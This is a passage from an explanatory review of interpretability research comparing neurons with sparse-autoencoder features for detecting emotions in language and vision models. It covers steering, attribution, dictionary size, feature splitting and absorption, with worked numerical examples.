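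They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of what each unit responds to, then used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features. Features also scored higher on precision, Opus's rating of how well the texts that activated a unit matched its description. In a smaller sample that the researchers read themselves, neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

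Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, made a similar comparison in a version of CLIP that processes images with a transformer. They gave each unit a "monosemanticity score", the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted towards pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A separate image network measured the similarity. When people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, their choice matched the score 79 per cent of the time.

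In CLIP's last layer, the 768 original coordinates scored 0.0135 on average. An SAE with the same number of features averaged 0.16, so the improvement didn't come only from having more units. Its best feature scored 0.82. When a different version of CLIP was used to measure the similarity, the averages were closer, at 0.48 for the original coordinates and 0.59 for the features.

The original coordinates were bound to score badly. They are active on every image, so almost every pair of images counts towards the average, and each coordinate's score will be close to the similarity of two random images, whatever its strongest images show. That would explain why the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Goh and colleagues also studied different neurons, from another kind of CLIP network and a layer with a privileged basis. Pach and colleagues therefore show that SAE features are better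 than arbitrary coordinates, but not that they are better than CLIP's happiness neuron.

### From polysemantic neurons to a verdict on emotion neurons

The argument for reading emotions from features rather than neurons has four steps:

1. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons.
2. Most neurons therefore respond to several unrelated things.
3. A unit that responds to several unrelated things can't give a reliable reading of an emotion.
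4. SAE features respond to one concept each, and these are concepts that the network uses.

Even if some concepts have to share neurons, emotions don't have to. The two-neuron layer could also give joy its own neuron, at (1, 0), and put anger at (0, 1) and sadness at (0, −1). Anger and sadness would then interfere with each other but not with the joy reading. This arrangement could suit a network that reads mostly joyful texts. The sentiment neuron may be an example, since sentiment matters throughout a review.

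Some evidence suggests that common concepts get their own neurons more often. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to compute an MLP layer's output from its input. They compared each transcoder feature's input and output directions with those of every neuron in the layer. Some features closely matched a single neuron on both, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7, and the researchers call these "neuron features". They were a minority of the dictionary but fired more than ten times as often as other features on average. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary but 57.9 per cent of all feature activations in the smallest model, and 37.1 per cent of the dictionary but 82.8 per cent of activations in the largest.

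These figures are compatible with the 82 per cent from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues took features from the middle of the network and counted each one equally, however rarely it fired. Shabalin and Piotrowski found few neuron features in early layers, and even in late layers these were a minority of the dictionary. A typical concept may therefore have no neuron of its own, even though concepts that are active most of the time often do.

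A polysemantic neuron does not always give a bad reading. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily texts that activate one unit can be told apart from texts that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range. Features that matched neurons also fired only about a third as often as those neurons, so they behaved roughly like neurons with a higher threshold. Raising the threshold on an emotion neuron may therefore improve its precision, but it will lower its recall.

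### The average neuron and the best neuron

Comparing 100 random features with 100 random neurons measures their average quality, but someone who wants to detect anger doesn't pick a neuron at random. The 8-billion-weight Llama model has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers. If one in 10,000 were excellent at detecting an emotion, the model would have about 46 such neurons, and a random sample of 100 would have a 1 per cent chance of including one. The sample could therefore make neurons look useless even if the model had an excellent anger neuron. Likewise, a high average for features doesn't guarantee a good feature for anger.

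A fairer test is to pick the best neuron and the best feature for a concept using the same labelled data, then compare them on new data. Sparse probing, which trains a probe on only a few selected units, comes close to this. Shabalin and Piotrowski used it on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, keeping only the most active neurons on each input. The neurons did at least as well as the features of all eight transcoders in the study.

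Transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. For 75.6 per cent of the phrases, the chosen transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase, while neurons almost never did. Yet the neurons' average AUC was 0.988, meaning that they ranked a text with the phrase above one without it nearly 99 per cent of the time. A neuron can therefore do very well on a labelled test even though it mainly responds to something else. Detecting sadness may be more like the broad classification tasks, while detecting a narrow state such as relief after a medical test may be more like finding a rare phrase. If so, single neurons would be better candidates for detecting broad emotions than narrow ones.

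Shabalin and Piotrowski found interpretable neurons for distress and apology in Gemma 3 27B. They adapted a test in which the model gets impossible arithmetic puzzles and the user keeps rejecting its answers. They condensed this test into one prompt, steered the model towards distress, and traced which neurons the steering affected. However, they used a language model to pick out neurons that fitted these themes, and they give no precision or recall for any of them, so the result shows only that such neurons exist.

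### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons comes from studying the wrong part of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, points out that earlier comparisons with SAEs treated the outputs of MLP layers as neurons. These outputs have no privileged basis, whereas the hidden activations inside the layer do.

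They compared the two by looking for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they kept the activations of the circuit's units and replaced those of all the other units in the comparison with averages. The circuit was faithful if the model still preferred the right verb as strongly as before. They also replaced only the circuit's units with averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

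Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect score on both tests, which closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

In another experiment, the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues found a neuron that, according to an automatic description, responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. By scaling this one neuron between zero and twice its normal activation, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

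A neuron can have a clear role in a small circuit and still be polysemantic, because the circuit shows what the neuron does on one task, not what else activates it. For the Dallas question, the researchers traced 257 neurons and hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results weaken the claim that neurons are useless for explaining a model, but a monitor would have to read a neuron on every kind of text.

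Groups of neurons are another alternative to single neurons, besides SAE features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes a method that finds groups of MLP neurons that work together, without labelled data. These groups did about as well as SAE features on interpretability tests. They were better for steering than both SAE features and directions computed as the difference between two average activations.

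### Testing features against random baselines

The last step of the argument, that each feature corresponds to one concept the network uses, is the hardest to check, because nobody has a list of a network's true concepts. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from known directions instead. They combined 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on the data, with 3,200 features each. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43 per cent. If real networks are similar, an SAE could reconstruct the activity well and still have no feature for a rarer emotion.

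Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones, using activity from real language models. In some restricted SAEs, they fixed either the encoder weights or the decoder directions at random values. In others, they let the decoder directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts.

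These baselines are only partly random, because training still adjusts the parts that the researchers didn't fix. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of one of the models, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows for a great deal of learning. The results show that the usual scores aren't enough to establish that features are meaningful, but they don't show that an ordinary SAE's features are meaningless.

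Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked at the weights instead of the activations. For each feature, they computed which word-pieces it makes more likely in the model's output, then checked whether the top ones were similar in spelling and meaning and whether the effect was concentrated on a few word-pieces. In two Gemma-2 models, only about a quarter of the features passed. That share depends on their thresholds, and the spelling test could reject a valid grief feature that promotes "sad", "tears" and "mourning". Even so, many features may have no simple effect on word choice, so a description of the texts that activate them can miss what they do.

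Features can also change when researchers train the dictionary again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and about 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and fewer than half of those were neuron features. Neurons don't have this problem, because everyone who studies the same model finds the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared a transcoder with a replacement for an MLP layer made of the layer's most active neurons plus a small trained correction. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately, but the neuron-based replacement kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to matter little to the model's behaviour.

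Heap and colleagues tested whether SAE features depend on the network being trained. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the activity. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature and judged whether marked words in a text activated it. In many cases, especially in the larger models, these judgments scored similarly for random and trained networks. A high score can therefore come from patterns in the text that a random network preserves.

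The features themselves differed, however. In the random networks, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few word-pieces in every layer, while in the trained networks they became less tied to particular word-pieces in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores miss how abstract a feature is. This matters for emotion because a feature that fires only on the word "sad" would be easy to explain and predict, and an SAE might well find one in a random network. A feature that also fires on "John wants to be alone", but not when the same words describe a cheerful hermit, would have to come from something the model had learned.

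## Emotion features found by sparse autoencoders

Claude 3 Sonnet has a dictionary feature for sadness that is active on the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". No word in this text names an emotion, so the feature must depend on something the model has inferred. Researchers have since looked for emotion features in several open models, and most report finding them, but they use "emotion feature" to mean different things. Some of these features respond to emotion words or make the model write them. Others respond to situations that tend to evoke an emotion, and still others give a text or a voice an emotional tone.

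### How attribution finds the sadness feature

When Templeton and colleagues ablated the features active on John's sentence, the sadness feature and one for the need to be alone had the largest effects on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". This method is slow because it takes a separate run for each feature at each word-piece, which can mean a few thousand runs for one sentence.

Attribution is a shortcut that estimates all these effects at once:

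attribution = a (g · d)

A feature's attribution is a(g · d), where a is its activation, d is its direction, and g is the gradient. The gradient measures how much a small change in each coordinate of the residual stream would change the model's score for "sad" minus its score for "happy". Suppose the stream has two coordinates and g is (0.5, 0.2). A sadness feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 2 has an attribution of 2 × (0.30 + 0.16) = 0.92. A feature for the word "alone", with direction (−0.28, 0.96) and an activation of 5, has an attribution of 5 × (−0.14 + 0.192) = 0.26. The "alone" feature is 2.5 times as active as the sadness feature but has less than a third of the estimated effect. Increasing the score difference by 0.92 multiplies the odds of "sad" over "happy" by about 2.5.

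The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, although the network is nonlinear. Templeton and colleagues therefore also ablated every active feature in their case studies, and the effects of ablation had a correlation of 0.8 with the estimates. For John's sentence, both measures ranked the same two features highest.

Some of the most active features were less informative, such as the one for "be" in "want to be". It would also fire on "John wants to be a pilot", so it does little to favour "sad" over "happy". The comparison also cancels out any feature that makes both words more likely, such as one that predicts an adjective after "feels". The ranking depends on which word "sad" is compared with. If "angry" replaced "happy", the sadness feature would probably still rank high, but a feature for general unpleasantness might drop out of the ranking.

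Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern when the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked 70th by activation. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features with the highest attribution were mostly tied to the input or output words, perhaps because the model did the relevant work before or after the layer they studied.

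Templeton and colleagues conclude that, halfway through the network, the model has partly inferred John's feeling but will go on to process what he said. A monitor that checked only the sadness feature would miss this further processing, and one that ranked features by activation might report that the text is about the word "alone".

### Words, situations and tone

One of the top two features for John's sentence represents a situation, the need to be alone, and people can want solitude without being sad. The other, the sadness feature, responds to text about sorrow, crying and mourning, so it is closer to the emotion itself, though it covers more than the word "sad".

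The texts that activate a feature can differ from the words or tone it makes more likely. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, encountered this mismatch while looking for a confusion feature in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a published dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 15, near the middle of the network. They first selected the feature that fired most distinctively on short scenes about confused people. Steering the model with it at four different strengths never produced a text that their judges labelled as confusion, and they concluded that Llama's training had blocked the emotion.

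They later multiplied the feature's direction by the model's output weights to see which word-pieces it promotes most, and found words like "street", "city" and "sidewalk". The feature represented a place where people get lost, and steering with it produced scenes of people lost in a city. They then searched the whole dictionary by output words and found a feature that promotes "clarify", "misconception" and "confusion". Steering with this feature produced confusion in all three test texts.

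A feature's output words can also mislead. This table shows some of the features that Presa and Oliveira tested in Llama. They generated a few texts with each feature and had five language models choose the emotion of each text. They counted a text if at least three models agreed.

| Word-pieces the feature promotes most | Result of steering |
|---|---|
| clarify, misconception, confusion | Confusion in 3 of 3 texts |
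| comedy, comedian | Embarrassment in 2 of 3 |
| atmospheric, feeling, impact | Awe in 3 of 3 |
| -lessly, -fully, -fulness | Horror in 7 of 7 |

The feature for comedy words looked like a perfect amusement feature but made the text embarrassing. The awe feature promotes hardly any words for awe. Presa and Oliveira suggest that it sets a scene, which later layers put into words. They suspect that the word endings in the last row come from words typical of horror, such as "relentlessly".

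They also found features for tone or style (register). They had each model narrate 60 scenes, either freely or with the instruction to "show, don't tell", meaning to convey feelings through gestures and sensations without naming them. One feature in Llama and one in Gemma 2 9B stood out under that instruction. When they raised the Gemma feature while the model described a couple breaking up over dinner, it wrote about clinking cutlery and an untouched plate of pasta, with no emotion words. Defining emotion features by the words they promote would exclude a feature like this, although it changes how the text conveys feeling.

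For monitoring, it matters most which texts make a feature fire. Presa and Oliveira mainly tested how features change the model's output, and they don't report how often their features fire on ordinary texts with or without the emotion. For nine emotions, including fear and nostalgia, they chose a feature because it fired distinctively on scenes they had written. Steering with that feature also produced the emotion, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone. But they used only five scenes per emotion, so the precision and recall of these features are still unknown.

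### From punctuation to emotion across the layers

If situations and emotions have separate features, a network might compute the situation features first. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, looked for this order in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer, with about 16,000 features each for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama. Their 9,870 texts came from people who had labelled their own emotions as anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust. Each prompt contained one text and ended with "the emotion implied is:", and they read the features at the final colon.

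For each emotion, the researchers kept the 5 per cent of features with the highest average activation. They grouped published descriptions of these features into 82 topics and had a language model sort the topics into syntax, concepts and emotions. In all three models, syntax features became active first, then concept features, then emotion features.

Shu and colleagues traced a path of features through Gemma-2-2B for one text about a plane that hit turbulence and suddenly dropped a long way. They ablated features in one layer and measured how much features in later layers changed. A feature for stunts and action sequences in layer 16 affected one for evacuations and emergencies in layer 17. That feature affected one for fear in layer 18, and the path ended at a feature for intense fear and horror in the last layer. The first two are situation features and would presumably also fire on a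 cheerful account of a film stunt.

This order offers a new explanation for why probes can often detect emotion in the middle layers. Shu and colleagues trained probes on the features and found that accuracy rose steadily through these layers, before features with emotion descriptions became common. They argue that the probes were detecting situations associated with particular emotions. If so, a middle-layer probe for fear might be detecting emergencies, in which case it would miss a person who is afraid of a phone call and flag a calm report about an evacuation drill.

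However, the boundary between concepts and emotions is blurry. The language model that sorted the topics was given only their names and classified "Emotional and Interpersonal Conflict Dynamics" as a concept. The order also applies only to the final colon, where the model prepares its answer, and emotion features could become active earlier, at the words of the story.

### Shared features, exclusive features and the case of disgust

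Shu and colleagues ablated the late-layer features to find those that affect the answer, and kept the 5 per cent with the largest average effect on the correct emotion's score. They then worked backwards to earlier layers. This left 105 features in Gemma-2-2B, 256 in Gemma-2-9B and 92 in Llama. Most of the early features affected several emotions about equally. Some late features, such as those for fear or for loss and sadness, affected only one emotion, while others, such as one for expressing emotions in general, affected all six.

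Several of the features that passed this test have little to do with emotion. One that affects five emotions responds to colons, which is unsurprising because the researchers read the features at a colon. Another matters for fear, but its description is about legal and regulatory issues. A large ablation effect is good evidence that the model uses a feature for its answer, but it doesn't show that the feature represents emotion.

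The number of exclusive features also depends on how researchers select them. A forum study of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, selected features for being exclusive to one emotion, so its finding that no feature belonged to two emotions was guaranteed. Suppose that a dictionary has 16,000 features unrelated to emotion, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing some activation threshold for each of six emotions. The chance of passing for exactly one emotion is 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 35 per cent, so this rule would yield more than 5,000 "exclusive" features in six separate sets. To learn something from exclusivity, researchers would have to check whether the features stay exclusive on new texts. Shu and colleagues allowed a feature to count for several emotions, so the mixture of shared and specific features they found doesn't follow from their selection rule.

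Unlike the other emotions, disgust had no selected feature in Gemma-2-2B whose description named it, Shu and colleagues found. The descriptions refer to power dynamics, or to identity crises and emotional turmoil. They conclude that the model represents disgust by combining related concepts. Presa and Oliveira, who used different layers and larger dictionaries, also searched for a dedicated disgust feature. Their best candidate worked only partly in Llama and hardly at all in Gemma. In each model, steering a single feature did produce disgust, but they had catalogued both features for the voice in which the model describes itself.

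A model without a dedicated disgust feature can still recognise disgust. Shu and colleagues measured recognition with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.60 for disgust, slightly more than for anger. Gemma-2-2B scored only 0.28, but putting one example of each emotion in the prompt raised this to 0.61. Six examples can hardly have taught the model what disgust is, so its low score was probably largely due to rarely answering "disgust".

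Shu and colleagues also improved recognition by using labelled texts to learn a multiplier for each selected feature. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the multiplier for a surprise feature was 1.41. Only 26 features changed by more than 10 per cent. The average F1 over the six emotions rose from 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.62 to 0.71 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.63 to 0.70 in Llama. Scaling the same number of random features made no difference. Adding examples to the prompt worked as well in Gemma-2-2B but less well in the other two models, and it usually transferred less well to other datasets.

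These gains show that the selected features are useful for adjusting the model. Shu and colleagues compared them with prompting and other sets of features, but not with neurons or emotion directions, so the gains don't show that features are better than those alternatives. The multipliers also depend on which mistakes the model makes. They turned anger down and surprise up, which would help a model that outputs "anger" too often even if it got no better at detecting emotion in the text.

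### Features taken from emotion words

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, started from single words instead of stories. They studied Gemma 2 9B at layer 9 and Llama 3 8B at layer 7, each about a fifth of the way through its network. They chose these layers because replacing the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction disrupted the model least there, not because the layers were known to represent emotion.

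For each of 26 emotions, one study collected up to ten related words, such as "joy", "joyful" and "joyous", and took every feature that was active on any of them. In Gemma, the combined English "emotion space" contained 8,249 features, about half of the dictionary. Many of these probably have nothing to do with emotion, because a word like "joyful" may also activate features for adjectives, for the ending "-ful" or for words that begin with "jo".

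Wu and colleagues then asked whether this space resembles the way people perceive emotion. They compressed the features into three dimensions, and words from the same emotion tended to group together. All three dimensions correlated significantly with human ratings of both valence and arousal. But the emotion labels guided the compression, so much of the grouping may come from the labels. Even if the method had placed the 26 groups at random, differences in their average valence would often produce a correlation above 0.1 with a given dimension, and with 9,215 English words, a correlation of 0.05 is already highly significant.

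In a second test, which didn't use the emotion labels, Wu and colleagues trained decision-tree models to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the features active on each word. Features that were in both the English and Chinese emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, and significantly better than features in neither space. With these shared features, models trained on one language's ratings could also predict the other's, though less accurately. As in other studies, predictions were better for valence than for arousal.

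This is good evidence that the features encode valence and arousal, but weaker evidence that they are specific to emotion. The features outside both spaces were inactive on every emotion word in the sets. Some of them may respond to computer code or long passages and rarely fire on single words, in which case they couldn't predict much about those words. A fairer comparison for the emotion spaces would be with features taken from equally large sets of words about food or furniture.

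The two studies may have found different kinds of emotion feature, which would explain why Shu and colleagues, unlike Wu and colleagues, saw them mostly in late layers. Inferring fear from a description of a falling plane takes more processing than recognising "fear" as an emotion word, so it may happen in later layers. Wu and colleagues found features that respond to emotion words, but their tests on single words can't show whether these features also fire on a story that never names the emotion.

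For steering, the researchers narrowed down each set of features. The words for fear activated 986 features in Gemma, which they reduced to 45 using a method that looks for shared patterns. They added the directions of the selected features to the model's activity while it wrote one sentence about each of 400 neutral words, and a separate classifier labelled the emotion of each sentence. Without steering, it labelled most sentences neutral. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the score for the intended emotion rose for all six emotions tested, including disgust.

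Features chosen for their response to isolated words can change the tone of whole sentences. When asked to react to a moving painting and steered towards anger, the model wrote that the painting was "an insult" that deserved scorn. Other examples are less convincing. When steered towards amusement, the model, responding as a customer who had queued for a sold-out product, wrote, "Disappointed, but trying to stay optimistic. Maybe they'll restock!" This is less negative than the text without steering, but it expresses little amusement. Some of the effect may therefore be a general shift in valence rather than the particular emotion.

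### Joy from two features

Wu and colleagues combined dozens of features for each emotion. Presa and Oliveira first looked for a single feature and combined several only when that failed, as it did for joy in Llama. There they added two feature directions, one for excitement (at a strength of 8) and one for reverent, grateful first-person writing (at 4.5). The model wrote three texts with this combination, and all five judges labelled all three as joyful. Steering with the excitement feature alone produced excitement, and steering with the other alone produced a reverent tone.

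Adoration required three features: romance, the same reverent voice and "show, don't tell". The judges answered a separate yes-or-no question for each emotion, so they could find both adoration and joy in the same text. With all three features, they found adoration in 12 of 15 judgments and joy in 3. Without "show, don't tell", they still found adoration in 12, but found joy in 8. The "show, don't tell" feature therefore helped to separate the two emotions, although it represents neither.

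CLIP also recognises some emotions through combinations, such as "success" and "grumpy" for jealousy, with weights that come from the network's own way of comparing an image with a text. Presa and Oliveira instead chose their combinations by intuition about what makes up an emotion, testing five for joy and five for adoration. Even if steering with one of these combinations produces joy, the model may not produce joy this way without steering.

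A combination of features is also a single direction. If the two directions in the joy recipe are perpendicular, the recipe pushes along a direction that is 0.87 parts excitement and 0.49 parts reverence. Another dictionary for the same layer might contain that direction as one joy feature. In Gemma, a single feature produced joy in 10 of 12 judgments. Recipes like those for Llama failed in Gemma on the harder emotions, typically because the combined push was so strong that the text became incoherent. Presa and Oliveira also found single features that produced joy in Llama when they asked the judges to pick one emotion from a list. Whether joy is "composed" of other features may therefore depend more on the dictionary and the test than on the model.

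### Counting 27 emotions

Presa and Oliveira report that they could produce all 27 emotions from a list by the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner in Llama, and 23 of them in Gemma. Single features produced the first 12 in both models. For each of the other 15, five judges chose from those 15 emotions, and the emotion passed if at least three judges chose correctly. All 15 passed in Llama and 11 passed in Gemma.

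Some of these passes come from features one wouldn't call emotion features. In Llama, the feature that produced disgust is the one most strongly associated with a chatbot's "As a language model" voice. Adoration passed through a feature for autobiographical writing set in the American Midwest, because the three-feature recipe succeeded on only one of three texts. Envy passed in Gemma with nonsensical text that contained words for envy.

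The counts also depend on the test. When Presa and Oliveira first asked the judges whether each text "primarily" expressed the emotion, only 3 of the 15 emotions passed in Gemma. The number rose to 11 after they tried more strengths, added other kinds of features and had the judges choose from a list. The first count may have been low partly because Gemma tends to convey an emotion through a scene. Llama's texts used emotion words 1.89 times as often, so a judge could more easily name the emotion.

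Presa and Oliveira argue that chance can't explain the results, because if five judges each picked one of 15 emotions at random, the probability that at least three would pick the right one is only about 0.3 per cent. But language models that read the same text don't choose at random, and they can share a mistake. When the researchers steered Llama with a randomly chosen feature, it produced incoherent text, and the judges labelled six of seven texts as confusion. The researchers also tried many features, strengths and recipes before choosing the ones they report. Putting many random features through the same search would give a better estimate of chance, but they used only two as controls.

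The strength at which a feature is applied also matters. A feature for aesthetic appreciation in Llama produced that emotion in three of three texts at a strength of 8, but produced confusion in three of three at 14. A sadness feature in Gemma was much more stable, producing sadness at every strength from 200 to 1,200. The two models' strength scales aren't comparable. A feature that keeps its effect over such a range is better evidence of a sadness direction than one that works at only one strength.

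### Emotion in a synthetic voice

Tone is hard to separate from content in text, because angry people use different words from happy ones. It is easier in speech, because the same words can be spoken in different tones. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, studied IndexTTS2, which uses a language model to turn text into a sequence of speech codes and then turns the codes into sound. They had it read each of 400 English texts in every combination of 20 voices and seven emotional styles, including neutral, producing 56,000 recordings. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on layer 16 of the language model, keeping 32 features active at each step.

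They then compared each emotional reading with a neutral reading of the same text in the same voice. A feature's score for anger is the share of angry readings in which it fires at least once, minus the share of neutral ones. A feature that fires in 95 per cent of angry readings and 90 per cent of neutral ones scores 5 points, while one that fires in 60 per cent of angry readings and 10 per cent of neutral ones scores 50. Features for emotion words or situations should score about zero, because the text is the same in both readings. High-scoring features should therefore respond to tone of voice, or to some other property that the emotional reference recordings share.

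This score doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires, so it would miss a feature that is active in every reading but much stronger in angry ones. Du and colleagues also tried scores based on strength and on single steps, but choosing features by the share of readings gave better control of all three emotions they tested.

Raising a small set of these features made neutral speech more emotional, and lowering them made emotional speech more neutral. Overall, this worked as well as or better than adding a single direction computed from average activity. Some individual features changed particular properties of the sound, such as pitch or brightness. Du and colleagues conclude that emotion in the synthetic voice comes from several features acting together. This is useful for adjusting a voice, but it makes reading a single feature as an emotion risky. A feature that raises the pitch of angry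 speech may also be active when the speaker is excited or asking a question.

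## How dictionary size changes the emotion features

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder's dictionary will have before they train it, and this choice affects which emotion features they find. A small dictionary for a language model might have one feature for sadness, while a larger one for the same model might have features for grief, loneliness and disappointment but none for sadness in general. A claim that a model has a sadness feature is therefore partly a claim about the dictionary used to study it.

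A larger dictionary can differ from a smaller one in three ways. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace a broad one. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but no longer fires on cases that a narrower feature now covers. A sadness feature might then fire on most sad texts but not on those about funerals. The larger dictionary can also have features for concepts that the smaller one missed entirely. Absorption is the hardest to notice, because every text that activates the broad feature still fits its description.

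### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. In this pattern, called splitting, the features in the larger dictionaries have similar directions but more specific meanings. The two larger dictionaries also had a nearby group of earthquake features that seem to be new, because they resembled nothing in the smallest dictionary.

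The case closest to emotion is a feature for inner conflict in the smallest dictionary. Some features with similar directions concern balancing trade-offs, and others close to these concern opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away. These themes have no clean boundaries, so a researcher looking for guilt would have to decide where guilt ends and indecision begins. Templeton and colleagues don't report how many narrower features the inner conflict feature became, so it's unclear how much of this variety comes from splitting.

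Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million word-pieces. About 2 per cent of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. Better training might reduce these shares. Some features counted as dead may instead be very rare, since a feature that fires once in 100 million word-pieces would probably not fire in a sample of this size.

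Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements mentioned frequently in the training data almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by its number of live features. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million word-pieces. If texts about relief after a medical test came up once in 5 million word-pieces, only the largest dictionary would be likely to have a feature for them.

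This rule comes from concepts with unambiguous one-word names, so it may not hold for emotions, which people often convey without naming them. A missing feature, such as the one for disgust in Gemma-2-2B, also doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary.

### What splitting does to recall

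Splitting affects a search for sad texts. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 sad passages, and the sadness feature of a small dictionary fires on 900 of them. A larger dictionary instead has three narrower features, each of which fires on different passages.

| Feature | Sad passages on which it fires | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness (small dictionary) | 900 | 90% |
| Bereavement (larger dictionary) | 300 | 30% |
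| Loneliness (larger dictionary) | 250 | 25% |
| Disappointment (larger dictionary) | 200 | 20% |
| Any of the three narrower features | 750 | 75% |

Switching to the larger dictionary and using its best single feature would lower recall from 90 to 30 per cent, although the model had not changed. Using all three features together raises recall to 75 per cent. The 250 sad passages that all three miss, at least 150 of which activated the old sadness feature, might activate other features that nobody has linked to sadness. Combining the features also combines their false alarms, so if each fired on 30 passages that weren't sad, the combination could fire on up to 90.

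Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure than precision, partly because an unbiased sample of texts about a concept is difficult to produce. Splitting can also distort tests of what a feature does. Liu and Deng point out that their method judges each feature separately, so a concept split across several features gets a diluted score. They suggest this is one reason fewer features passed their tests in a Llama dictionary than in a Gemma dictionary half its size.

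### How absorption creates gaps

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always clear. It used Gemma-2-2B with published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S (F1 score of 0.81), but it didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead.

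The "short" feature had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Its direction pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S signal. On the word "short", ablating this feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. The effect was no longer significant when the S component was removed from the feature's direction before ablation.

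Absorption happens because an SAE's training rewards sparsity. Suppose sadness has the direction (1, 0) and bereavement (0, 1), and every passage about bereavement is also sad, so these passages produce the activity (1, 1). If each direction has its own feature, both features must have an activation of 1 on these passages, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. If the bereavement feature instead has the direction (1, 1) and the sadness feature has the encoder weights (1, −1), the sadness feature has an activation of 1 on an ordinary sad passage but 1 − 1 = 0 on one about bereavement. The bereavement feature then reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly by itself, and the penalty, which scales with the length of the feature's direction, falls to 1.41λ.

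Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simpler penalty that counts only the activations. If p is the share of passages with both concepts, q is the share with only the broader one, and δ is the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the average penalty is proportional to

p(2 − δ) + q

If 2 per cent of passages are about bereavement and another 8 per cent are sad for other reasons, full absorption lowers the average number of these two features active per passage from 0.12 to 0.10 without adding any error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general condition. A dictionary recovers features reliably if turning one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. Sadness and bereavement don't meet this condition here, because bereavement never occurs without sadness.

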